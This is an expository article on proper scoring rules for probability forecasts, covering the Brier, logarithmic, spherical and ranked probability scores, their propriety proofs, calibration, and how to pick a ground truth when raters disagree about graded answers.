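# Proper scoring rules for graded judgements and disputed answers

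## Probability reports, graded scales and answers that people dispute

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts, built so that forecasters expect the best grade when they state what they really believe. Such a rule could grade forecasts of how a panel will rate a lie told to protect a friend, where the panel gives one whole number from 1 (clearly permissible) to 5 (clearly wrong). Suppose a forecaster thinks 4 is the most likely rating and gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

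Statisticians worked out most of the arithmetic for grading a forecaster decades ago. It is harder to decide which answer to grade her against. If a panel gives a rating of 4 and half the public thinks the panel is wrong, it isn't obvious that 4 is the right answer to use.

Scoring rules began in meteorology as summaries of how well weather forecasts had done. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces their spread from there into economics, psychology and machine learning. People use them to get honest and careful probabilities from forecasters, usually by paying for them, and to compare forecasters or forecasting methods afterwards by averaging their scores over many questions. Forecasting websites do both at once. Good Judgment Open ranks its users with a score introduced in 1950, and Metaculus uses one introduced in 1952.

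### Report, belief, outcome, score

The forecaster's belief is the set of probabilities she holds. Her report is the set she states, which may differ from her belief. The outcome is the panel's rating. A scoring rule takes the report and the outcome and returns a number.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better, while most recent work treats them as penalties. Below, a score is a penalty, so lower is better, unless the text calls it a payment.

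Before the panel answers, the forecaster can't know her score, but she can work out what to expect. She takes the penalty she would suffer under each possible rating and weights it by how likely she thinks that rating is. Writing S(r, y) for the penalty on report r when the outcome is y, her expected score is

0.1 × S(r, 1) + 0.1 × S(r, 2) + 0.2 × S(r, 3) + 0.4 × S(r, 4) + 0.2 × S(r, 5).

Her expected score is weighted by what she actually believes, and her report is an input to S, so she can change the report but not the weights. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the belief, no report has a lower expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

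On a graded scale, it matters whether a rule is strictly proper or only proper. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between the outcome and the average rating a report implies. Our forecaster's average is 3.5, and if she reports honestly she expects a penalty of 1.45. She would expect the same penalty if she reported half her probability on 3 and half on 4, because that also averages 3.5. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) describes such a rule as proper but aimed only at the expectation. An honest report minimizes her expected penalty, but so does any other report with the same mean, so readers learn nothing reliable about her uncertainty.

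### Why the obvious payment fails

Meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He pointed out that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful ones. A forecaster who noticed this could either ignore the scoring system or choose whichever forecast would score best. Brier observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He conceded that this might be impossible in general, but it seemed possible to him for forecasts stated as probabilities.

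The first scheme most people would think of doesn't do it. Pay the reporter the probability she placed on what happened: if she says 0.7 for rain and it rains, she gets 0.70, and if it stays dry she gets 0.30. Now suppose she really does believe 0.7. An honest report earns her, in expectation,

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she instead reports 1, she collects the full payment when it rains and nothing when it doesn't, so her expected payment is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. This is more than she would expect from reporting her actual belief of 0.7.

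With a belief of 0.7, her expected payment for a report r is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. For a general belief p, the slope is 2p − 1, so anyone with a belief above one half should report 1 and anyone with a belief below it should report 0. People with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 should therefore submit the same report. *Scores FAQ*, a help page on the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of a fair die. Reporting the true probability of rolling a six, about 17%, earns an expected payment of roughly 0.72, but reporting 5% earns 0.80.

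The same thing happens on the five-point scale. Under this payment, our forecaster expects 0.26 if she reports her five probabilities honestly and 0.40 if she assigns all the probability to rating 4. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal", and that it encourages people to overstate the probability of whichever outcome they think most likely.

More sophisticated formulas can also reward dishonest forecasts. One such formula penalises spread, which squared error ignores, by adding the forecast's variance to the squared distance between its mean and the outcome. Statisticians proposed it in the 1990s for choosing between models, and it resembles the textbook split of error into bias and variance. But the forecaster chooses the variance she reports, so she can reduce her penalty by reporting zero. With the beliefs above, an honest report has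 an expected penalty of 2.90 (1.45 for the squared error and another 1.45 for the variance), while claiming to be certain of a 4 has an expected penalty of 1.70. Lindgren traces the mistake to the bias-variance interpretation, which implicitly assumes that the reported distribution is the true one.

Brier's remedy was to penalize the squared distance between the reported probabilities and what happened, which removes the gain from exaggerating. All formulas that reward honesty need somebody to supply an outcome, and the right outcome to supply depends on what the reporter meant by her number.

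### What a reported 0.7 can mean

Take the claim that it is wrong to lie to protect a friend, and suppose somebody attaches the number 0.7 to it.

Someone who answers 0.7 may mean that there is a 70% chance the claim is true. On this reading, the claim is either true or false, and the number describes her uncertainty about which. One outcome can't show that she was right to say 0.7, but a long run of outcomes can count for or against her. Lindgren gives the example of a weather service. It rains on 70% of the days when the service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for its other percentages. Forecasters call such probabilities calibrated.

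She may mean instead that the claim is true to degree 0.7. "Petr is tall" might be such a claim if Petr is slightly above average height. We can measure him to the millimetre, leaving nothing uncertain, and still hesitate to call the sentence plainly true or plainly false. Fuzzy logic is the branch of logic that works with such degrees, which run from 0 for totally false to 1 for totally true. They aren't probabilities, because the two combine differently, as Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) explain in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*. If two claims each have probability 0.7, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how the claims are connected. If each is instead true to degree 0.7, the degree of the joint claim depends only on those two degrees and the logician's rule for "and". A rule that takes the smaller degree gives 0.7.

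Or she may mean that 70% of people agree with the claim. A survey could check this, and it could be true even if the claim were completely false. Some logicians have tried to define degrees of truth using such proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry describes a "voting semantics" in which a statement's truth value is the proportion of people who accept it. Without further assumptions, these proportions behave like probabilities. They combine as degrees of truth should only if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism and judges compound statements consistently with it.

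It is easy to confuse the chance reading with the share reading, and even specialists do it. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found both in research on language classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and attach a probability to each. Some researchers treat the probabilities as the program's confidence, so about 90 of 100 answers given with probability 0.9 should be correct. Others treat them as a prediction of how human readers would divide over a particular text. Baan and colleagues quote a standard explanation of calibration, that an event assigned 70% should occur 70% of the time, and point out that "event" could refer to the program being right or to a reader choosing that label. If a program spreads its probability evenly over every answer, that could mean that all the answers are reasonable, or that users shouldn't trust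 the program.

The report in the panel example can be read in the same two ways. Two forecasters might both submit (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), one because they have little idea how the panel will rule, and the other because they have interviewed many people about this lie and are nearly sure that 40% would choose a 4, 20% a 5, and so on. If a large survey found that 90% of people choose a 4, the second forecaster would have to admit a serious mistake, while the first might be untroubled. Both would still receive the same score from the panel's single rating, because their reports are identical.

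### How a ground truth can fail

The ground truth for a question is the answer that a score uses as the outcome. For rain, it comes from a gauge the next morning. For other questions, the ground truth can be inadequate in several ways, which need different fixes.

The answer may arrive too late to help people who need to know now whose forecasts to trust. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would settle it early, but someone who forecasts No has to wait until 2030 to be proved right.

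Sometimes waiting doesn't help, because nobody will ever observe the answer. For example, we can't find out whether the friend would have come to harm if the liar had told the truth, because the liar didn't.

Judges also make mistakes. A panel member may misread the case, or click through it to collect a fee. When this happens, there is a better answer than the one recorded. Using more judges, or more careful ones, should help, at least if they don't all make the same mistake.

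Judges can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. If it asks about a lie told "to protect a friend", one judge might picture protecting him from a violent ex-partner and another from an awkward dinner. They could rate the lie 1 and 5 even if their moral views were exactly the same. Rewriting the question might fix this, but adding more judges wouldn't.

People may also disagree after reading the same clear description and thinking about it carefully. One may give a 2 and another a 5, with no authority that both accept as final. Baan and colleagues list hate speech and the emotion in a text among the subjective tasks where this happens.

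These last three failures can look identical because each produces ratings that don't match. Baan and colleagues consider telling reasonable variation from noise an unsolved problem, and say nobody is sure how many raters it takes to measure a split reliably. Most datasets of labelled text record only one person's answer per item, which hides the disagreement. Even a well-measured split can mislead. If everyone in one town rates an item 2 and everyone in the next rates it 5, the combined shares describe neither town.

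The instructions given to raters also matter. Designers can ask raters for their own views or ask them to apply a single standard. Under a single standard, a rating that departs from it is an error by definition. This makes scoring easier, but it means the designers have chosen a side in the dispute before the rating begins.

There are four competing views on what to score a forecast or an answer against when the true answer is disputed or unavailable. The first is that someone with authority should rule on the question, and that the ruling then counts as the outcome. The second takes the spread of judgements in a stated population as the target, so a forecaster who says 40% of that population will choose a 4 does well if about 40% do. The third, peer prediction, uses no outside answer and scores each person's answer by its statistical relation to other people's answers. The fourth scores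 a forecast against other people's forecasts on the same question, which stand in for an outcome that is years away or will never come.

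## Why a strictly proper score rewards an honest report

The four views differ on which answer to feed into a scoring rule, but the mathematics after that is the same. For a yes-or-no question, the proof takes one line of algebra.

### The yes-or-no case

Let p be a forecaster's belief that it will rain tomorrow, and r the probability she reports. Her Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry, so she expects

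p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't contain r, so she can't change it by reporting differently. The second is a square that is zero when r = p and positive for every other report, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

If she believes 0.7, an honest report gives her an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Reporting 1, which was her best move under the linear payment, raises it to 0.30.

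She expects 0.21 even when she is honest, because she doesn't know whether it will rain. Lindgren derives a more general version of the identity, in which any forecast's expected squared error is the outcome's variance plus the squared gap between the stated and true means. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p).

The logarithmic score gives the same result by a different route. The penalty is −ln r if it rains and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope as r changes is

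(r − p) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope of the expected penalty is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest when r equals p. If her belief is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.611 when she reports 0.7 and 0.765 when she reports 0.9. Reporting 1 makes it infinite, because she thinks there is a 30% chance of being completely wrong.

Brier argued from frequencies instead of beliefs. He showed that a forecaster who repeats the same probabilities every time gets the best average score if they match how often each outcome occurs. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. Saying 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42, which is better than the 0.44 for saying 0.2. (His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these scores are double those from counting the error for rain alone.) He concluded that a forecaster who writes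 down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The economist K. C. Border reports in his lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, that people generally credit Brier with the first strictly proper score, but he finds Brier's argument hard to follow. Border credits I. J. Good with proving the logarithmic case shortly afterwards.

### More than two answers

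With several categories, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them. Each category is a yes-or-no question of its own, such as whether the panel will give a 4, so we can add up the results we already have. With beliefs p₁, p₂ and so on, and reports r₁, r₂ and so on, the expected penalty is

1 − Σ pⱼ² + Σ (rⱼ − pⱼ)².

Again the report appears only in a sum of squares, which is zero only if every reported probability is honest.

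The panel forecaster from the previous section assigned probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) to 1 through 5. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.74 if she reports those probabilities, 1.20 if she reports certainty of a 4, and 0.90 if she splits her probability equally between 3 and 4. Under squared distance from the mean, the equal split had the same expected penalty as the honest report.

For the logarithmic score, misreporting adds Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ) to the expected penalty. This amount is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. It follows that Σ pⱼ ln(rⱼ / pⱼ), taken over the categories the forecaster thinks possible, is at most Σ (rⱼ − pⱼ), which is at most zero because the reported probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The added penalty is the negative of the first of these sums, so it is at least zero. The panel forecaster expects a penalty of 1.47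 if she reports honestly and an infinite one if she claims to be certain of a 4.

Neither proof uses the order of the ratings, which is the next section's subject.

### Every proper score comes from tangents

The Brier and logarithmic proofs look unrelated, but there is a single picture behind both, and it covers every other proper score too.

If the forecaster always reports her true belief p that it will rain, the graph of her expected Brier penalty against p is the arch p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. If she always reports 0.9 instead, her penalty is 0.01 when it rains and 0.81 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is the straight line 0.81 − 0.80p. The line touches the arch at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at 0.25 and the arch at 0.21, so exaggerating adds 0.04 to her expected penalty.

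Each report has its own line, which touches the arch at one point. The heights of the line's two ends are the penalties for that report. For a report of 90%, the penalty is 0.81 at the left end, where rain is impossible, and 0.01 at the right end, where it is certain. You can recover the whole scoring rule from the arch by drawing its tangents and reading off the heights of their ends.

The linear payment fails this test. Written as a penalty, a report of 0.9 receives 0.1 if the event happens and 0.9 if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is the line 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the forecaster's actual belief. Honest reports give the arch 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 the line is at 0.34, below the arch at 0.42, so somebody who believes 0.7 expects a smaller penalty from reporting 0.9.

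With more than two categories the arch becomes a dome and the lines become planes. Write H(p) for the expected penalty of an honest forecaster whose beliefs are p. Statisticians call H the entropy of the score. Write ∇H(p) for the list of slopes of H at p, and eᵢ for the forecast that gives category i a probability of 1. The dot below means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The McCarthy–Savage theorem says that a score is strictly proper exactly when

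S(p, i) = H(p) + ∇H(p)·(eᵢ − p)

for some strictly concave H, meaning a dome with no flat stretches. The right-hand side is the tangent plane at p, read off at the corner where category i is certain. Two technicalities apply. If the dome has a sharp edge, any plane that rests on it there will do. And the theorem covers scores whose penalties are finite, except that giving zero probability to something that then happens may cost an infinite amount.

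Suppose S has this form, and a forecaster with beliefs p reports r. Her expected penalty under p is H(r) + ∇H(r)·(p − r), which is the height at p of the tangent plane to the graph of H at r. Because H is strictly concave, its graph lies below each tangent plane except at the point where they touch. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest, at H(p), only when r = p.

The other direction starts from any strictly proper score. For a fixed report, the expected penalty is a sum of fixed penalties weighted by the beliefs p, so its graph as p changes is a plane. At each p, reporting p honestly gives the lowest expected penalty, so the expected penalty for honest reports follows the lower edge of all these planes, which is always concave. The plane for a report r meets that edge at r and never goes below it, so it is a tangent.

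John McCarthy published a version of this in 1956 without a proof, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with the first clear statement of propriety in its modern sense. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) gave a full proof in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, using convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result. In the same year, Leonard Savage treated scoring rules as a foundation for subjective probability and described his representation of them as "figurative". In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery published a rigorous version of Savage's representation, along with a theorem for outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities. That theorem is still central to the theory in Waghmare and Ziegel's review. Researchers have since built proper scores for outcomes such as points on a sphere and whole trajectories.

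The theorem is also a recipe for making scores. Take H(p) = 1 − Σ pⱼ². Its slopes are −2pⱼ, and the formula gives

S(p, i) = 1 − Σ pⱼ² − 2pᵢ + 2Σ pⱼ² = 1 − 2pᵢ + Σ pⱼ².

This is the Brier score with the squares multiplied out. Now take H(p) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, the Shannon entropy of information theory. Its slopes are −ln pⱼ − 1, and nearly everything cancels:

S(p, i) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ − ln pᵢ − 1 + Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ + 1 = −ln pᵢ.

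A third choice is H(p) = −‖p‖, where ‖p‖ = √(Σ pⱼ²) is the length of the list of probabilities treated as an arrow. This gives the spherical score, S(p, i) = −pᵢ / ‖p‖, which came out of psychology in the 1960s. We can prove directly that it is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, her expected penalty is −‖p‖ times the cosine of the angle between the arrows p and r. This is lowest when the arrows point in the same direction. Two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 never do, so only an honest report minimizes her expected penalty.

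We can multiply any of these scores by a positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing which report is best. An organiser who would rather pay forecasters than fine them can therefore pay $10 minus $10 times the Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question, so that forecasters never owe money.

### What a misreport costs

The gap between the tangent plane and the dome is the expected loss from reporting r while believing p:

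d(p, r) = H(r) + ∇H(r)·(p − r) − H(p).

When a forecaster believes p but reports r, the expected loss in score is called a Bregman divergence. It is the squared distance Σ (rⱼ − pⱼ)² for the Brier score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ) for the logarithmic score, and ‖p‖ − Σ pⱼrⱼ / ‖r‖ for the spherical score.

A divergence measures how far a report is from a belief, and it can change if the two are swapped. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 loses 0.154, while one who believes 0.9 and says 0.7 loses 0.116, so overclaiming is penalised more than underclaiming in this case. The Brier score gives a penalty of 0.04 for either mistake. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Savage implying that, for yes-or-no questions, a proper score's divergence can be symmetric only if it is a multiple of the squared difference between report and belief,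 (r − p)².

You often can't derive a proper score from a chosen distance between probability distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two of the most common distances, Hellinger and total variation, don't correspond to any proper score.

A small misreport raises the expected penalty only slightly. If our forecaster believes 0.7 and says 0.75, her expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.2125, an increase of 25 cents at $100 per point. The increase grows with the square of the gap between belief and report, so a proper score gives her a strong reason to avoid large distortions but only a weak reason to avoid rounding.

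The shape of the dome also gives a forecaster a reason to learn more before she reports. Suppose she believes 0.7 and could study a pressure chart that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. Her expected Brier penalty would then be 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, against 0.21 without the chart. The difference of 0.04 is the value of the chart's information, the quantity named in the title of McCarthy's 1956 paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*. Because H is concave, honest forecasters never expect to do worse by learning something, whichever proper score they face.

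### Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores compared

All three scores reward honesty, but they penalize mistakes very differently. The table shows the penalty on a yes-or-no question by the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It adds 1 to the spherical score so that a perfect forecast gets zero.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
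| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.605 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.908 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical scores limit how badly a forecaster can do on a single question. If it rains, someone who gave rain one chance in a thousand scores hardly any worse than someone who gave it one in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, the two differ by 2.303, as do forecasts of one in a hundred and one in ten. The logarithmic penalty for reporting zero for something that happens is infinite, so no number of good forecasts can repair the forecaster's average. Whether this is a fault depends on the subject. A forecast of dam failure may be needed precisely to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand, but an infinite penalty makes little sense for a panel member who occasionally clicks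 the wrong button.

These differences can change which forecaster comes out ahead. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and two forecasters never vary their reports. Anna always says 0.01 and Ben always says 0.25. Anna's long-run average Brier penalty is 0.098 and Ben's is 0.113, so Anna is ahead. Under the logarithmic score, Anna's average penalty is 0.470 and Ben's is 0.398, so Ben is ahead. The spherical score also ranks Anna first. More data won't remove the disagreement, because these are already long-run averages. A forecaster who always said 0.1 would beat them both under every strictly proper score, but propriety doesn't guarantee how two forecasters who are both wrong will rank. Waghmare and Ziegel say this is unavoidable and that evaluators have to choose a score suited to the application.

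In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish published a result, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, that helps with the choice. Suppose many people use the forecasts. Each can pay some cost c to avoid a loss of 1 if it rains, and does so when the reported probability is above c. Anna's report of 0.01 misleads the people whose cost is between 0.01 and 0.1, who should take precautions and don't. Ben's report of 0.25 misleads those whose cost is between 0.1 and 0.25, who take precautions they don't need. Each misled person loses, on average, the difference between c and 0.1.

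Adding up these losses with equal weight on every value of c gives the Brier divergence, apart from a factor of 2. Weighting each c by 1 / (c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic divergence. That weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and about 101 at c = 0.01. Anna does badly under the logarithmic score because she misleads the people who can protect themselves most cheaply, and that score gives them the most weight.

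Someone who can choose the score after seeing the forecasts can sometimes choose which forecaster wins. It is safer to pick the score beforehand and explain which errors matter to the people who will rely on the forecasts.

### Calibration and the rest of the score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts that show why a forecaster did well or badly, which an average score alone does not show. The split uses the same algebra as the yes-or-no proof, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs.

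Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each of 20 days. She says 0.8 on ten of them, and it rains on six of those. She says 0.2 on the other ten, and it rains on two. Her average Brier penalty is 0.22. Overall, it rains on 8 of the 20 days, a base rate of 0.4.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability she gave and how often it rained. When she said 0.8, it rained 60% of the time, a squared gap of 0.04. When she said 0.2, it rained 20% of the time, so there was no gap. The average is 0.02. Despite the name, a lower number is better, and zero means perfect calibration.

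Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency of rain in each group and the base rate. The groups have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.2, each 0.2 away from the base rate of 0.4, so resolution is 0.04. Her score improves by this amount because her forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends on the weather alone. The parts combine as

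0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

She could have cut her penalty to 0.20 by saying 0.6 whenever she said 0.8, without knowing anything more about the weather. A forecaster who said 0.4 every day would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.24, worse than she did, because his forecasts didn't distinguish one day from another. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between stated and observed probabilities isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful.

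Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for any proper score, replacing the squared gaps with the score's divergence and the uncertainty term with its entropy. For these 20 days, the split for the logarithmic score is 0.052 − 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.639.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare the scores of people who answered different questions. A forecaster in a desert can get an excellent Brier score by forecasting a 1% chance of rain every day. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

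A skill score can strongly distort reports when it is computed from a single forecast. Suppose the reference forecast gives a 0.1 probability of rain, so its Brier penalty is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the reference's, which makes her errors on dry days count 81 times as much as her errors on wet days. If she believes there is a 70% chance of rain, she maximizes her expected skill score by reporting about 0.03. Averaging the penalties over many forecasts before dividing reduces the distortion, and Murphy showed that for the Brier score it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

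### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares expected penalties, and that comparison predicts what a forecaster will report only under certain conditions.

The reporter must care only about her expected score, an assumption Border states before proving anything. If $200 is worth less than twice as much to her as $100, she may misstate her belief to make her payment less risky. An organiser who knew exactly how she valued money could adjust the payments to cancel this out, but few would know that in practice. The proof also doesn't cover someone who mainly wants to finish first or to please whoever hired her. A later section takes up the empirical question of how often real reporters violate this assumption.

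The proof also assumes that she can't affect the outcome, since it holds her beliefs p fixed while she considers different reports. If the panel reads her forecast before it rates the lie, the probabilities of its ratings may depend on what she reports. She might then minimise her expected penalty by choosing a report that pushes the panel towards an easily predicted rating.

Finally, somebody has to observe the outcome, and whether they do must not depend on the forecaster's report. The theorem doesn't specify where the outcome should come from, so the score rewards an honest forecast of whatever the organiser records. A forecaster who is certain that the lie deserves a 5, but expects the panel to give it a 2, gets her best expected score by putting her probability on 2.

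## Scoring graded answers and whether near misses should count

Suppose the panel gives the lie a 4. Our forecaster reported (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) for the ratings 1 to 5. A rival reported (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), the same five numbers in a different order. Both gave the actual rating a probability of 0.4, so both have a logarithmic penalty of 0.916. Both also have a Brier penalty of 0.46, because the Brier score sums the squared errors regardless of where they fall on the scale.

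But the rival put 0.4 on ratings 1 and 2, at the permissible end of the scale, while our forecaster put 0.4 on 3 and 5, the ratings next to the correct answer, 4. Statisticians have argued since the 1960s about whether she should get a better score for being closer.

### The ranked probability score

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a score that separates the two. The ranked probability score, or RPS, turns the scale into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold between neighbouring ratings. Adding up a report's probabilities from the bottom of the scale gives a forecast for each question, and the RPS is the sum of their Brier penalties:

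RPS = Σₖ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

Here F(k) is the reported probability of a rating of k or lower, y is the actual rating, and 1[y ≤ k] equals 1 if y is k or lower and 0 otherwise. If the actual rating is 4, the sum is as follows.

| Will the rating be... | Answer | Our forecaster | Penalty | Rival | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1? | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 or lower? | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
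| 3 or lower? | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 or lower? | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| RPS | | | 0.25 | | 0.46 |

(The rival's RPS equals his Brier penalty only by coincidence.)

The RPS is strictly proper because each row of the table is a Brier score. The forecaster's expected penalty on each question is lowest when she reports her true cumulative probability, so an honest report minimises all four terms. No other report does as well, because the four cumulative probabilities determine the probabilities of the five ratings by subtraction. A misreport raises her expected penalty by the sum of the squared differences between the reported and believed cumulative probabilities.

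Published RPS values aren't always comparable, because some authors divide the sum by the number of thresholds so that the score runs from 0 to 1. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) does this. Our forecaster's 0.25 would then become 0.0625.

Haas and colleagues also point out that an ordered scale has no natural distance. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The RPS counts every step equally. An organiser who disagrees can multiply each threshold's penalty by a positive weight, and the score stays strictly proper because it is still a sum of Brier scores, now weighted. For example, the owner of a website that removes posts rated 4 or above might give triple weight to the threshold between 3 and 4. The choice of grades also weights the score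 implicitly. Splitting "clearly permissible" into two grades adds a threshold, and so an extra penalty for misjudging cases at that end of the scale.

### Why plain distance fails

A simpler way to give credit for near misses could be to penalize a forecaster by the average distance between each possible rating and the panel's rating, weighted by the probabilities she reported. If the panel's rating is 4, our forecaster's penalty would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.90.

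This rewards false certainty. Before the panel rates the lie, she expects a penalty of 1.30 if she reports honestly and 0.90 if she claims to be certain of a 4. By her own beliefs, any probability she places on a rating of 1 will be 2.5 grades out on average. The figures for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.5, so she minimises her expected penalty by putting all her probability on 4. Under the RPS, honesty has the lower expected penalty, at 0.65 compared with 0.90 for claiming certainty.

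The RPS removes the extra penalty that plain distance places on admitting uncertainty. At each threshold, let u be the probability that her report puts on the wrong side. Plain distance adds u to her penalty, whereas the RPS adds u². The difference, u(1 − u), is the same whichever side turns out to be wrong, so it depends only on how spread out her report is. Under plain distance, she can avoid this extra penalty by reporting certainty she doesn't have.

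We can also write the tax as a distance. If X and X′ are two independent draws from her report, they land on opposite sides of a threshold with probability 2u(1 − u). Adding up over the thresholds gives

RPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E means the average over the draws. For a rating of 4 this is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, as before.

The identity carries over to continuous scales, such as a slider from 0 to 100. There is then a threshold at every point, and the sum becomes an integral:

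CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

This is the continuous ranked probability score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as meteorologists' most popular score for quantities on a continuous scale, and it is strictly proper for any forecasts with a finite average. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecaster who names a single value, it is the distance between that value and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery recommend it partly because it allows single-value and probability forecasts to be compared directly. Suppose the slider ends up at 40. Someone who said exactly 50 gets a penalty of 10, while someone who spread her probability evenly over the whole slider gets a penalty of 9.3.

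Squaring the distances doesn't make the simpler method proper, because it produces the improper formula from the 1990s that adds a forecast's variance to its squared error. Uncorrected distances are still common. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) lists several studies that trace epidemics or rumours to their source and grade a method by the distance from its top guess to the true source. The paper proves that this measure is improper, and that averaging the distance over the whole forecast is also improper because it rewards overconfidence.

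### The case for ignoring near misses

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to what happened. The logarithmic score is local, unlike the RPS. The statistician José Bernardo argued for locality in 1979, writing that we should judge a scientist's final conclusions only by the probability she attached to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote this and call it debatable, noting that atmospheric scientists had argued the opposite.

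On a scale with three or more answers, the only scores that are both local and strictly proper are the logarithmic score and versions of it that are rescaled or have amounts added that depend only on the outcome. Bernardo proved a version of this for continuous quantities. For ratings, a short argument works if the penalties vary smoothly.

Let sᵢ(q) be the penalty when rating i occurs and the forecaster had given it probability q. Suppose she reports her true probabilities pᵢ. If she then moves a small amount of probability from rating 2 to rating 1, her expected penalty changes in proportion to p₁s₁′(p₁) − p₂s₂′(p₂), where sᵢ′ is the derivative of sᵢ. Under a proper rule this difference must be zero, since otherwise she could lower her expected penalty by moving probability in one direction or the other. So pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) must be the same for every rating.

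If p₁ stays fixed while some belief shifts from rating 2 to rating 3, the product for rating 1 doesn't change, so the product for rating 2 can't change either, even though p₂ does. The product must therefore be constant, which means the penalty has the form −a ln p + b. The argument fails with two answers because fixing p₁ also fixes p₂. Every score for a yes-or-no question is local in this sense, including the Brier score.

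On a graded scale, an organiser therefore has to choose between using a local score and giving credit for near misses. That credit depends on the probabilities of ratings that didn't occur, which a local score doesn't use.

### Five football matches

Much of the recent argument has been about football, where a match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued that the score should depend on the type of scale. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is no better than a guess of 49, but if the temperature is 10 degrees, 9 is a much better guess. They treated football results like temperatures, because a team leading by one goal is one goal from a draw and two from defeat.

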